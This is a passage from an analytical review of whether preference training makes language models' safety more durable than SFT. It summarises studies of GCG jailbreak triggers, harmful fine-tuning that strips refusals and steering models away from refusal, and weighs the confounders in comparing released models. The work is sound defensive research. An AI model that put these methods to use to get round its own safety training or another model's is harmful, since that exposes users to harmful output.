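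The engineers would not learn which part of a recipe to copy even from a clear result. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models differed in durability because their developers had used different safety data. They could not investigate further, because none of the developers had published that data or the details of how they filtered it.

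## Claims that preference training makes released models more robust

The bank's engineers suspected that preference optimization explained why one of their models kept its refusals. The best-known comparison of released models by training method seems to support this. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that models trained for safety with preference methods were much harder to jailbreak than those whose safety training used only SFT. (Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers harmfully despite its safety training.) But the researchers attacked the models with prompts, not fine-tuning, and the two groups of models differed in much more than the training method.

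### Thirteen models and one attack

The attack, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for a string of text, or trigger, to add to a harmful request. It revises the string step by step to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The finished trigger usually looks like nonsense. Earlier work had suggested that a trigger found on one model would also work on others. Meade and colleagues noticed the difference between training methods while testing that claim.

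They measured how much a trigger raised the attack success rate:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\big).$$

Like other measures of change, this one slightly flatters models with poor initial safety, most of which were outside the preference group.

The preference group had six models: Llama 2-Chat at 7B and 13B, Gemma at 2B and 7B, and two versions of Starling-7B. The other seven were Vicuna and Guanaco (7B and 13B each), Koala-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5-7B. Meade and colleagues describe only the first six as having had safety training with RLHF or DPO. Of the other seven, they use only Vicuna-7B and Koala-7B as examples of safety through SFT, and the remaining five may have had little deliberate safety training of any kind. The split is therefore not quite between preference optimization and SFT, though people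 often describe it that way.

Triggers found on Vicuna, or on Vicuna and Guanaco together, had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or the later Starling model. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. OpenChat also resisted the triggers, although it was not in the preference-trained group.

Searching for a trigger directly on a preference-trained model did not help much either. Three searches on Llama-2-13B-Chat, each lasting up to a day, raised the success rate by an average of 4 points. One of the resulting triggers succeeded on 3 of the 25 test requests, and the other two never worked.

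### SFT models built on Llama 2

Meade and colleagues also trained their own SFT models from the Llama-2-7B base, which makes their evidence considerably better than a comparison of released models alone. They compared three of their models with four released ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers without a trigger, averaged over five sets of test questions.

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers (%) |
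|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preference optimization, after SFT | 0.0 |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimization | 1.0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B (their own) | SFT on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.2 |
| Saferpaca-7B (their own) | SFT on 20,000 general and 2,000 safety examples | 2.1 |
| SelfAlign-7B (their own) | SFT on answers a base model wrote under human guidelines | 4.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | SFT on answers from a larger model | 12.0 |
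| Koala-7B | SFT on answers from a larger model | 20.4 |

On these scores alone, the team's own SFT models were about as safe as the preference-trained ones, and DistilLlama2 was safer than Starling. But GCG succeeded against the team's three models and Vicuna within the first few steps of its search. It succeeded more slowly and less often against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling, with large differences from one trigger to the next. Triggers found on other models also worked more often on the SFT models, especially Koala and Saferpaca.

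On four SFT models, the triggers worked even better on 25 new requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on quite different subjects, such as hate speech. The effect was weaker on a set called Q-Harm, but that set probably understates it, since the paper's examples from it include a question about which country the Dutch live in, which seems hard for any model to answer harmfully.

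The team trained a fourth model, Lima-7B, on a well-known set of 1,000 high-quality examples that was not designed for safety. The model answered 63 per cent of the test questions harmfully, and the team left it out of the main comparison. All four of the team's models used SFT on the same base, with the same learning rate and batch size, but the share of questions they answered harmfully ranged from 0.2 to 63 per cent. For initial safety, at least, one can predict almost nothing from knowing that a model was trained with SFT without also knowing what was in the data.

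### Resistance to prompts and durability under fine-tuning

A trigger changes the request, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, and a model can resist one but not the other. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers in the five test sets, and triggers from other models had almost no effect on it, but Qi and colleagues removed most of its refusals with brief fine-tuning. Fine-tuning allows far more freedom than searching for a trigger, because it can adjust billions of weights by any amount, while a trigger is a short string of existing tokens.

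If the bank expects hostile customers, it might still care about triggers, and the finding is then relevant but limited. Meade and colleagues tested one attack, GCG, and claim only that it seldom reliably finds effective triggers for the preference-trained models, not that none exist. When they tried to reproduce an earlier team's results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, their figures differed substantially from the originals and varied widely between triggers. They used only three triggers per model, so some of the apparent robustness could be luck. They also judged only whether an answer was harmful, not whether it was relevant or useful to an attacker, and they cut answers off after 64 tokens.

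This is the claim as it stood in April 2024. The later version has a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, without the outright denial of universality. The new title is about transfer between models, so the change alone neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about training methods.

### Did preference training cause the difference?

There is a decent case that preference training made the released models more robust. Three separate developers trained the models in the preference group, so the result does not depend on a peculiarity of Meta's recipe. Starling is particularly useful evidence because it came from a small team rather than a large company with its own safety staff and annotators.

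DistilLlama2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat make an even better comparison. They share a base model, size, chat format and system message, and DistilLlama2 was trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. It learned to refuse almost exactly as Llama-2-7B-Chat does, but it did not gain the same resistance to triggers. Neither the base model nor the initial refusal rate can therefore explain the difference in resistance.

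Even so, Llama 2-Chat and DistilLlama2 differ in much more than the use of preference optimization. Meade and colleagues trained DistilLlama2 for one epoch on single-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of publicly shared chats. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on many attempts to trick it, gave it more safety training in total, and used PPO, which might change a model in some way that SFT does not. Any of these differences might explain why Llama 2-Chat resists triggers.

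Saferpaca has the same problem. It has only 2,000 safety examples, compared with roughly 100,000 in Meta's own experiment. A fairer test would give an SFT model as many adversarial prompts as its preference-trained counterpart.

Llama 2-Chat is also an imperfect example of preference optimization, because until its fourth version Meta relied on rejection sampling, which trains with the ordinary SFT loss. Much of the difference between Llama 2-Chat and the home-made models may therefore come from the choice of answers and prompts rather than the training objective.

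Nobody trained a matching SFT model for Starling. The nearest thing is OpenChat-3.5-7B, whose identical chat format suggests that Starling's developers started from an OpenChat model. If so, comparing the two is close to a before-and-after test of preference training. But OpenChat gave few harmful answers to begin with (2.2 per cent, against 2.9 and 1.0 for the two Starling models), and it was the exception that resisted triggers from Vicuna and Guanaco. This pair therefore provides weaker evidence than the Llama models that preference training protects against transferred triggers.

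The system messages differed too. Meade and colleagues gave Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat a long message that told them to be safe and avoid harmful content. Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT had shorter messages about being helpful and polite. This could explain part of the gap between models such as Starling and Vicuna, and perhaps why OpenChat did well. It can't explain all the differences, because Gemma resisted the triggers with no system message, and the triggers worked on the models the team trained itself, even though it had used Llama 2's system message in training.

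The bank's engineers were particularly interested in DPO, but the group that Meade and colleagues define as models trained with "RLHF or DPO" may contain no DPO models. Meta used rejection sampling and PPO for Llama 2, Google reported RLHF for the first Gemma, and the title of Starling's release announcement mentions reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Even if preference training caused the resistance to triggers, the engineers could not assume that DPO would have the same effect.

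### Researchers label the same models differently

Sorting models by training method only works if researchers agree on how each model was trained, and they often do not. The table compares how three studies describe the safety training of four model families.

| Family | Meade and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2: RLHF or DPO | Llama 3: SFT, then DPO | Substantial safety training |
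| Gemma | RLHF or DPO | No specific safety fine-tuning described | Not tested |
| Qwen | Not tested | Qwen2.5: GRPO | Details unknown |
| Mistral | Not tested | No safety-specific fine-tuning | Details unknown |

The most serious disagreement is about Gemma. Meade and colleagues count it among the models that developers trained for safety with preference methods. Taraghi and colleagues point out that Google's report describes no specific safety fine-tuning, although safety was one consideration in choosing the data for SFT and RLHF. Both descriptions are defensible because Google used RLHF but did not explain how much of it concerned harmful requests.

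The two entries for Qwen conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different generations. Taraghi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, whose reward model took harmlessness into account. Hossain and colleagues tested Qwen3, whose report names no safety step, though they apply their description to the whole Qwen family. The labels also leave out much of each recipe. "GRPO" omits Qwen2.5's SFT and DPO stages, and "SFT, then DPO" describes only part of one of Llama 3's six rounds.

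Taraghi and colleagues inferred that Mistral released its model without safety-specific training, because Mistral's paper describes no safety step and the company said the model has no moderation mechanism. Hossain and colleagues left the question open, which is the more cautious reading.

Such choices can decide the outcome of a comparison. Suppose a researcher uses Taraghi and colleagues' results on harmless fine-tuning to test whether safety from preference training lasts. The researcher has to decide from one vague passage in Google's report whether Gemma belongs in the preference group. If Gemma is included, the group contains both the most stable of the four models (Llama 3) and the only one with a significant decline (Gemma). If Gemma is left out, the group consists of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and preference training looks protective.

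Papers also use the term "RLHF" differently. Huang and colleagues use it as an umbrella term that includes PPO and DPO, whereas Meade and colleagues list RLHF and DPO as alternatives. A statement that "RLHF models" are more robust could therefore refer to different sets of models in the two papers. In their table of defences against harmful fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues record only whether each experiment started from an "aligned" or a "non-aligned" model, not how the developer had aligned it.

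### What a survey of harmful fine-tuning can add

The survey by Huang and colleagues is closer to the bank's question because it concerns fine-tuning rather than prompts. It presents SFT and RLHF as the two usual ways to align a model before users fine-tune it. However, its main experiment does not compare SFT and RLHF models after the same fine-tuning, which would be needed to support advice to prefer RLHF.

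The experiment compared two copies of the Llama-2-7B base model, one safety-trained with SFT and one not. The researchers fine-tuned both on film reviews mixed with different shares of harmful examples. Safety training made the model slightly more resistant, but the advantage disappeared when the share of harmful data was high enough. The experiment did not test a copy trained with RLHF, so it can show that this SFT helped a little, but not that RLHF would have helped more.

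The SFT in this experiment was also unusual because it repeated 1,000 safety examples for 50 epochs, which brought the training loss almost to zero. Meta's SFT for Llama 2 used far more examples and only two epochs. The slight benefit may therefore reflect the effect of memorizing a small set of refusals more than the effect of SFT in general.

The survey does list evidence that RLHF doesn't guarantee durability. Its table of attacks includes a November 2023 study in which researchers removed RLHF protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That study concerns closed models and has no SFT model for comparison, so it doesn't establish which method would have lasted longer. The table also includes work in which both SFT and preference optimization on harmful examples undermined a model's safety, as ORPO did to Gemma 2 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

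## Why differences between released models do not identify a cause

Even if researchers agreed on how to label every released model, the bank's engineers could not tell from the labels whether DPO made one of their two models more durable. They would need to know how durable the same model would have been without DPO, but the developer released only the version with it.

### The missing comparison

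König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of changing a recipe as a difference between two outcomes for that recipe. Let $\psi$ be everything else in the recipe, $Y(1)$ the model's durability with DPO and $Y(0)$ its durability without it. The effect of DPO is then

$$\tau(\psi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid \psi],$$

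where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random variation between training runs. A laboratory could estimate both terms by training the model with and without DPO. A released DPO model provides only the first, and a released model without DPO provides the second for a different $\psi$.

Suppose a researcher nevertheless compares the average durability of the two groups. Let $A$ be 1 for models that had DPO and 0 for the others. The difference between the averages has two parts:

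$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A{=}0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A{=}1]}_{\text{effect of DPO}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid A{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid A{=}0]}_{\text{difference without DPO}}.$$

The last part is how much more durable the DPO models would have been than the others if no model had received DPO. If a researcher assigned DPO by coin toss, this difference would be zero on average. Developers choose their methods for their own reasons, so it could be large and have either sign. It is zero if the two groups are exchangeable, meaning that they do not differ systematically in anything else that affects durability. König and colleagues point out that nobody can check this from the released models alone.

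### Factors that vary together

In the harmful fine-tuning tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave unsafe answers 21 per cent of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 65 per cent of the time. One possible cause is the preference method, since Meta used DPO and Google lists RLHF for Gemma 2. If that explained the gap, DPO would make safety less durable than RLHF does. But the two models also differ in other ways that could explain it, which the table lists.

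| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | How it could affect durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 8 trillion tokens | About 15 trillion tokens | The base model may already refuse some requests |
| Size | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | The same learning rate can disturb one model more than another |
| Architecture | Google's design | Meta's design | The same adapter may alter a larger share of one network |
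| Teacher model | A larger model, unnamed | 405B model, role only outlined | A student can copy its teacher's way of refusing |
| Safety data | No amounts | Types of prompt, no amounts | More varied refusals may be harder to remove |
| Stages and order | SFT with distillation, RLHF, merging | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | A later stage can strengthen or weaken earlier refusals |
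| Choice of checkpoint | Average of several models | Averages, with the "best performing" model used for the next round | The developer may favour safety or other abilities |

A confounder is a factor that varies with the suspected cause and also affects the outcome. Training choices tend to vary together because the same circumstances influence several of them. A company that can pay for a million preference comparisons can probably also pay for many safety examples. Training choices also change together over time. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta replaced PPO with DPO and increased the pretraining data from 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion.

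Comparisons between older and newer models have misled researchers before. Newer models seem to score higher on MMLU than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation, which looks like the result of better designs. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) suspected that developers had increasingly trained their models on material resembling the tests, so they fine-tuned both old and new models on such material. A chart from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems shows that the old and new models then followed the same trend.

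A developer's decision to release a model can also distort a comparison. Suppose developers release only models that refuse at least 95 per cent of harmful requests in the developers' own tests, and both DPO and safety data help a model reach that level. Released models without DPO would then tend to have more safety data, because they would usually need more to qualify, even if DPO and safety data were unrelated among all the models developers trained. This selection would make DPO look less useful than it is, whereas a rich developer's ability to afford both would make it look more useful.

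### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers fine-tune four models in the same way and measure the percentage of harmful requests that each still refuses. Two of the models had preference training and a large amount of safety data, and both score 80. The other two had no preference training and little safety data, and both score 50. All these numbers are invented. Let $P$ be 1 for a model with preference training and $S$ be 1 for a model with much safety data, and suppose that the effects simply add up:

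$$\text{score} = 50 + aP + bS.$$

The four models show only that $a + b = 30$. The table lists three explanations that fit all four models perfectly, and what each predicts for a model that had preference training but little safety data.

| Effect of preference training ($a$) | Effect of safety data ($b$) | Score with both | Score with neither | Predicted score with preference training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
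| 30 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 0 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| −10 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

If the bank's engineers added preference training to their less durable model, it could gain 30 points, gain nothing or lose 10. If the researchers tested a hundred more models and every one had either both ingredients or neither, they would know the 30-point difference more precisely but still could not tell how much each ingredient contributed.

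A single model that breaks the pairing is more informative than those hundred. If a model with preference training and little safety data scores 65, then $a$ is 15 and, provided the effects add up, $b$ is 15 too. But the two ingredients might reinforce each other, so the researchers would add an interaction term, $cPS$, which applies only when a model has both. They would then know only that $a = 15$ and $b + c = 15$. To separate $b$ from $c$, they would need a model with much safety data and no preference training. If that model scored 55, safety data alone would add 5 points and the combination another 10.

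This works only if the new models resemble the others in every other respect. A model from another developer usually separates two factors that had occurred together, but it also differs in several new ways. Even if each of the seven factors in the table above is reduced to two versions and none of them interact, there are eight unknowns (seven effects and a starting level). Taraghi and colleagues tested only four released models, as did Zhang and colleagues.

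Comparing more models of the same kind does help account for chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used three base models pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of the 75 base models the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples. All 150 resulting models had a billion parameters and would have identical entries in any table of training methods.

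The models still differed in how often jailbreaks succeeded. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49 per cent of the variance, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the order of the post-training examples for 19 per cent. These shares are uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for pretraining data is 12 to 70 per cent), and they concern resistance to prompts, which may not carry over to fine-tuning. But they suggest that part of any difference between two released models could be chance. Publishing the seeds would not remove that chance. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own computers, the new model was vulnerable to different jailbreaks from the original, almost as if they had changed the seed.

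### Factors that developers do not disclose

Researchers can sometimes correct for a confounder by comparing only models that match on it. If the confounder is the amount of safety data, they would compare models trained on the same amount, some with DPO and some without. The invented example has no such matching models. Researchers would also need to know how much safety data each model was trained on, and none of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral reports gives that amount in full.

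*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), a study of how pretraining data affects a model's factual answers, calls unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies". It suggests sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change their conclusion. In the invented example, a hidden factor with a 30-point effect would explain the whole difference. Differences in safety data could plausibly have an effect that large, so the analysis would not support the claim about preference training.

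*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives an idea of how far off such estimates can be. It examines an estimate by Ho and colleagues of how quickly developers learn to get better results from the same resources. Ho and colleagues used the size, data and year of existing models, but had no measure of how good each laboratory's methods were. In their estimate, ten times as much data lowers the part of the loss that depends on data by about 9 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent in experiments that kept the method fixed. Whitfill suggests that the missing measure explains the gap, but calls this a first pass because the figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their sample.

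His simulations also show that the standard calculation can err in either direction. He set the true rate of progress at 45 per cent a year. The calculation gave 16.5 per cent when laboratories with better methods tended to use more data, and 93 per cent when they tended to use less. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but the same uncertainty applies to estimates of DPO's benefit. A developer with a large safety team might use both DPO and more safety data, which would make DPO look more effective than it is. Another might add DPO because its model was hard to make safe, which would hide the benefit.

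Researchers can sometimes estimate what a developer has not disclosed. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had base models write thousands of texts without a prompt and classified the results. The share of texts that resembled web pages correlated strongly (0.92) with the share of web pages in the pretraining data. Safety data has no equally convenient proxy. The released model's refusal rate is the obvious candidate, but DPO may have increased that too. Comparing only models with equal refusal rates would then remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

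### One name for several treatments

The definition of $\tau$ assumes that "with DPO" means the same thing for every model, but the versions that Meta, Alibaba and Mistral used for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Ministral 3 differed in the loss, the preference pairs or both. Even if all three recipes were fully disclosed, grouping the models would average the effects of three different treatments. If Meta's version added 20 points to durability and the other two added nothing, the average would be about 7 points, which matches none of the three effects.

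A more exact label, such as "DPO with adversarial prompts and an added SFT term" for Llama 3, solves this problem by defining a clear treatment. But perhaps only Meta has used that treatment, in which case researchers cannot separate its effects from those of everything else Meta did.

### Effects that depend on the base model

Even without a subscript, $\tau(\psi)$ depends on the recipe, so the same treatment could help one base model and harm another. Preference training might add little to a model that already refuses consistently after SFT, but much to one that refuses inconsistently. König and colleagues note that pooling many model families gives a more precise average that may not apply to the family researchers care about, while estimating the effect for each family separately requires more models per family than developers release.

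Hossain and colleagues found weak signs that post-training made Qwen3, but not Llama 3, less harmful after tampering. Alibaba and Meta used different base models and different post-training, so the effects could have gone in opposite directions because of the base models, the post-training or the combination. Researchers would have to apply both recipes to both base models to find out.

### A test case from mathematics

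*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can move from a fair test of reasoning to a claim about causes. The researchers gave models school mathematics problems and blocked the most likely token at the start of each word, so the model had to continue with the second most likely. They then counted how many problems the model could still solve, out of those it normally solved.

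The comparison covered base and post-trained versions from four model families, including the Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo 2. The table gives the percentage of performance each version retained.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 | 90 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 48 | 40 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36 | 75 | 39 |

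Kamijo and colleagues used the same blocking rule, prompts and scoring for every family. They took this as evidence that the differences among the four smaller models came from post-training recipes rather than from the intervention. Identical testing makes it less likely that the test produced the differences, and subtracting the base model's score removes some of the advantage a family had before post-training. But the gain still depends on the base model as well as the recipe. Gemma 3 12B, which gained most, was the largest of the four, and the same study found that larger models generally coped better.

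The 70B result weakens the recipe explanation. If Meta's recipe failed to provide this kind of robustness, the larger Llama model should not have gained 39 points. Meta adjusted its data for different model sizes, so the two recipes may differ, but size could also have changed the effect of nearly the same training. The 70B figures come from single runs on 100 problems and use a slightly different measure, the ratio of accuracy with blocking to accuracy without it. On that measure, the 8B model's figures are still 14 and 16.

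The same doubt applies to Qwen2.5. Its smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, retained 6 per cent both before and after post-training, so Llama was not the only family with a model that gained almost nothing. The 7B version's gain of 40 points may also be partly due to an unusually weak base model, which retained only 8 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the 3B base and 52 per cent for the 14B base.

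The study offers a possible mechanism as well. For each blocked token, it measures how much less likely the replacement was:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{preferred token})}{p(\text{replacement})}.$$

If the preferred token has a probability of 0.8 and the replacement 0.1, $\Delta S$ is 3 bits. Post-training raised $\Delta S$ in the other three families, which suggests that it made those models more certain of their preferred words. In Llama, $\Delta S$ did not rise at either 8B or 70B, but the gain still appeared at 70B. The lack of a rise is therefore not enough to explain the missing gain at 8B.

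Kamijo and colleagues found that the main pattern held when they changed the numerical precision and when they used random sampling, and that giving Llama 3.1 8B more room to answer did not help it. These checks make it more likely that the differences are real, but they cannot show what caused them. The team says in its limitations section that it cannot tell whether the Llama exception reflects the recipe or "an unmodelled confound".

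### What comparisons of released models can do

If the bank only wants to choose between two models, its engineers can fine-tune and test both. They do not need to know whether DPO, safety data or luck made one better, because they will use the model as a whole. They need to know the cause only when they want to change a model, for example by adding preference training to the one that did worse.

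Comparisons of released models can also refute sweeping claims. Llama 3 had DPO in every round, yet it proved vulnerable in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, so DPO does not guarantee durable safety. One counterexample is enough to show this, even without a matching model that skipped DPO. But the result does not show that DPO is useless, since Llama 3 might have lost its refusals even sooner without it.

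Some comparisons hold more factors fixed. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability across languages, compared models across a grid of families and sizes, which let the researchers estimate the effect of size within a family while holding the architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture fixed. This design is less suited to studying durability, because developers often use different post-training recipes for different sizes, as Alibaba did for Qwen3. A difference in durability between sizes could then come from the recipe. Training new models from a shared base, as Meade and colleagues did with Llama 2, rules out the base model as a cause of differences between them.

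Finally, released models can suggest what to test in an experiment. Liu and colleagues collected details of 92 base models and trained a statistical model to predict their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding architecture and data to size and number of training tokens as predictors reduced the prediction error by 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Pretraining data with 15 to 25 per cent code seemed to balance performance on programming and language tasks, and models trained on more web data did worse on a test of truthfulness.

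The team then trained 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures to check both patterns. The results largely agreed with the predictions, although a model with 50 per cent web data did slightly better on one measure of truthfulness than one with 30 per cent. The runs were short and tested abilities rather than safety. Liu and colleagues write that causal claims require experiments, and they present their analysis of released models as a way to decide which experiments are worth running. The apparent advantage of preference training could be tested the same way, by training one base model with and without it on the same safety data.

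## Experiments that vary the training method on one base model

Several groups have trained copies of one model with different methods and compared the copies, so differences between base models cannot explain the results. Most of these experiments measure only how often the finished copies answer harmful requests. The bank's engineers also need to know what happens when someone fine-tunes the copies afterwards, which far fewer experiments test.

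### SFT, reasoning and ORPO on three base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning SFT, used examples in which reasoning about whether the request is safe comes before the answer. The third was ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT on the better answer. Each run updated all the weights for three epochs, and the team matched settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

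The team then tested each model on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 StrongREJECT prompts, which included direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. It measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Base model | Training | StrongREJECT ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
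| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 72.1 | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 7.9 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 0.0 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| | Reasoning SFT | 4.3 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 3.8 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

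ORPO had the lowest ASR on both tests for all three models, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT is well within sampling error for Qwen3. But ORPO models refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Models trained with ordinary SFT refused between 36 and 62 per cent of harmless prompts and answered more of the harmful ones than ORPO models did. Only reasoning SFT on Gemma made a model much safer with almost no over-refusal. The bank's customers would rarely ask questions as misleading as these test prompts, so refusal rates in normal use would probably be much lower.

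Before this training, Qwen3 answered 33.3 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts harmfully, compared with 72.1 per cent for Gemma 2. SFT lowered Gemma's rate by more percentage points (41 against 26), but it lowered Qwen's by a larger share of its starting value (78 per cent against 57). Which model improved more therefore depends on whether one compares absolute or relative reductions.

The training data also differed between methods. Both kinds of SFT used 20,000 prompts, including 4,000 about safety. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so the team matched the safety prompts against BeaverTails, the public safety dataset they came from, and trained ORPO on 11,179 prompts. It is unclear from the paper how many of those were general prompts. If they included all 4,000 safety prompts, safety made up at least 36 per cent of ORPO's data, versus 20 per cent for both kinds of SFT.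 Some of ORPO's advantage could come from that larger share.

Nguyen and colleagues left out online methods such as PPO, in which the model writes new answers during training. With them, each method would have generated different training data, which would have confounded the comparison. The choice is sensible, but it means the experiment omits a step in the industrial recipes of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Ministral 3, which all learned from answers that they or their predecessors had written.

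Nor did the team fine-tune the finished models. Besides jailbreaks, it tested steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it is answering and leaves the weights alone. With $h$ for the original activation, $v$ for a direction associated with refusal and $\alpha$ for the strength of the push, steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying. Most tests pushed towards refusal, to find out whether developers could correct a model this way. In one test the team pushed the Gemma ORPO model away from refusal, and over-refusal fell from 31.2 to 20.4 per cent while ASR rose only marginally. This suggests that the push did not easily switch off the model's refusals of harmful requests. But fine-tuning can change any weight, so it may remove refusals that survive a push in one direction.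 Steering could not be used to compare methods on Llama, because even moderate pushes ruined the general ability of all three versions.

The steering experiments relied on measurements of where refusal happens inside the network. Unexpectedly, in all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning SFT. Sorting models into "preference-trained" and "SFT only" would instead group the two kinds of SFT together.

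### An experiment in which ORPO came last

ORPO's success does not mean that preference methods in general are safer, or even that ORPO is the best of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of one SFT version of the original LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. (KTO learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, rather than from pairs.) PPO and DPO did best on safety. ORPO did worst, and its safety score fell sharply on questions from datasets it had not trained on.

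The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO only with two kinds of SFT, so PPO and DPO could still be better than all three. They also used ORPO in place of a separate SFT stage, as its inventors intended, whereas Janiak and colleagues applied it to a model that had already been through SFT.

The definitions of safety also differed. Janiak and colleagues' safety score combines harmful answers, unjustified refusals and a broader rating of harmlessness. A model that refused a third of harmless prompts would lose points on this score but not on ASR. Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with human annotators on 98.4 per cent of safety ratings, so errors by the judge probably do not explain the low ranking.

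### Fine-tuning after SFT and DPO

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did fine-tune their models after safety training. They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and gave one copy extra SFT on 256 safety examples and another on about 10,000. The examples paired harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. They also report a DPO version in an appendix. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, updating all the weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

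| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 0 | 66.96 | 67.88 |

DPO did not prevent the collapse. After 100 harmless examples, the DPO version went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering two thirds of them. It ended 19 points better than one SFT version and 7 points worse than the other. The two SFT versions ended 26 points apart, although they shared a method and differed mainly in the amount of safety data.

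Even the 7-point gap is hard to interpret. A separate table in the paper gives 63.4 per cent, not 59.6, for what appears to be the same test of the larger SFT version, so half the gap could be chance. The training settings also differed, with SFT running for five epochs at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and DPO for two epochs at one twentieth of that rate. The paper does not give the number of preference pairs, and it describes DPO's starting point only as "the base model", which may mean Meta's Instruct version.

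The test was also very severe. Without extra safety training, the model's MMLU score fell from 69 to 55 per cent after 100 examples, and to 28 per cent after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Hossain and colleagues discarded results from models that had lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on a harder version of the exam, whereas this model had lost a fifth after only 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, all four models answered between 68 and 75 per cent of harmful requests, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

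Fine-tuning with LoRA did much less damage. After 100 examples, the model without extra safety training answered only 2.4 per cent of harmful requests, and its MMLU score barely changed. After 5,000 examples, however, it answered 45 per cent. For the larger SFT version, the rates were 11 and 31 per cent. The bank would probably use LoRA, but Guo and colleagues do not report the DPO version's results under that method.

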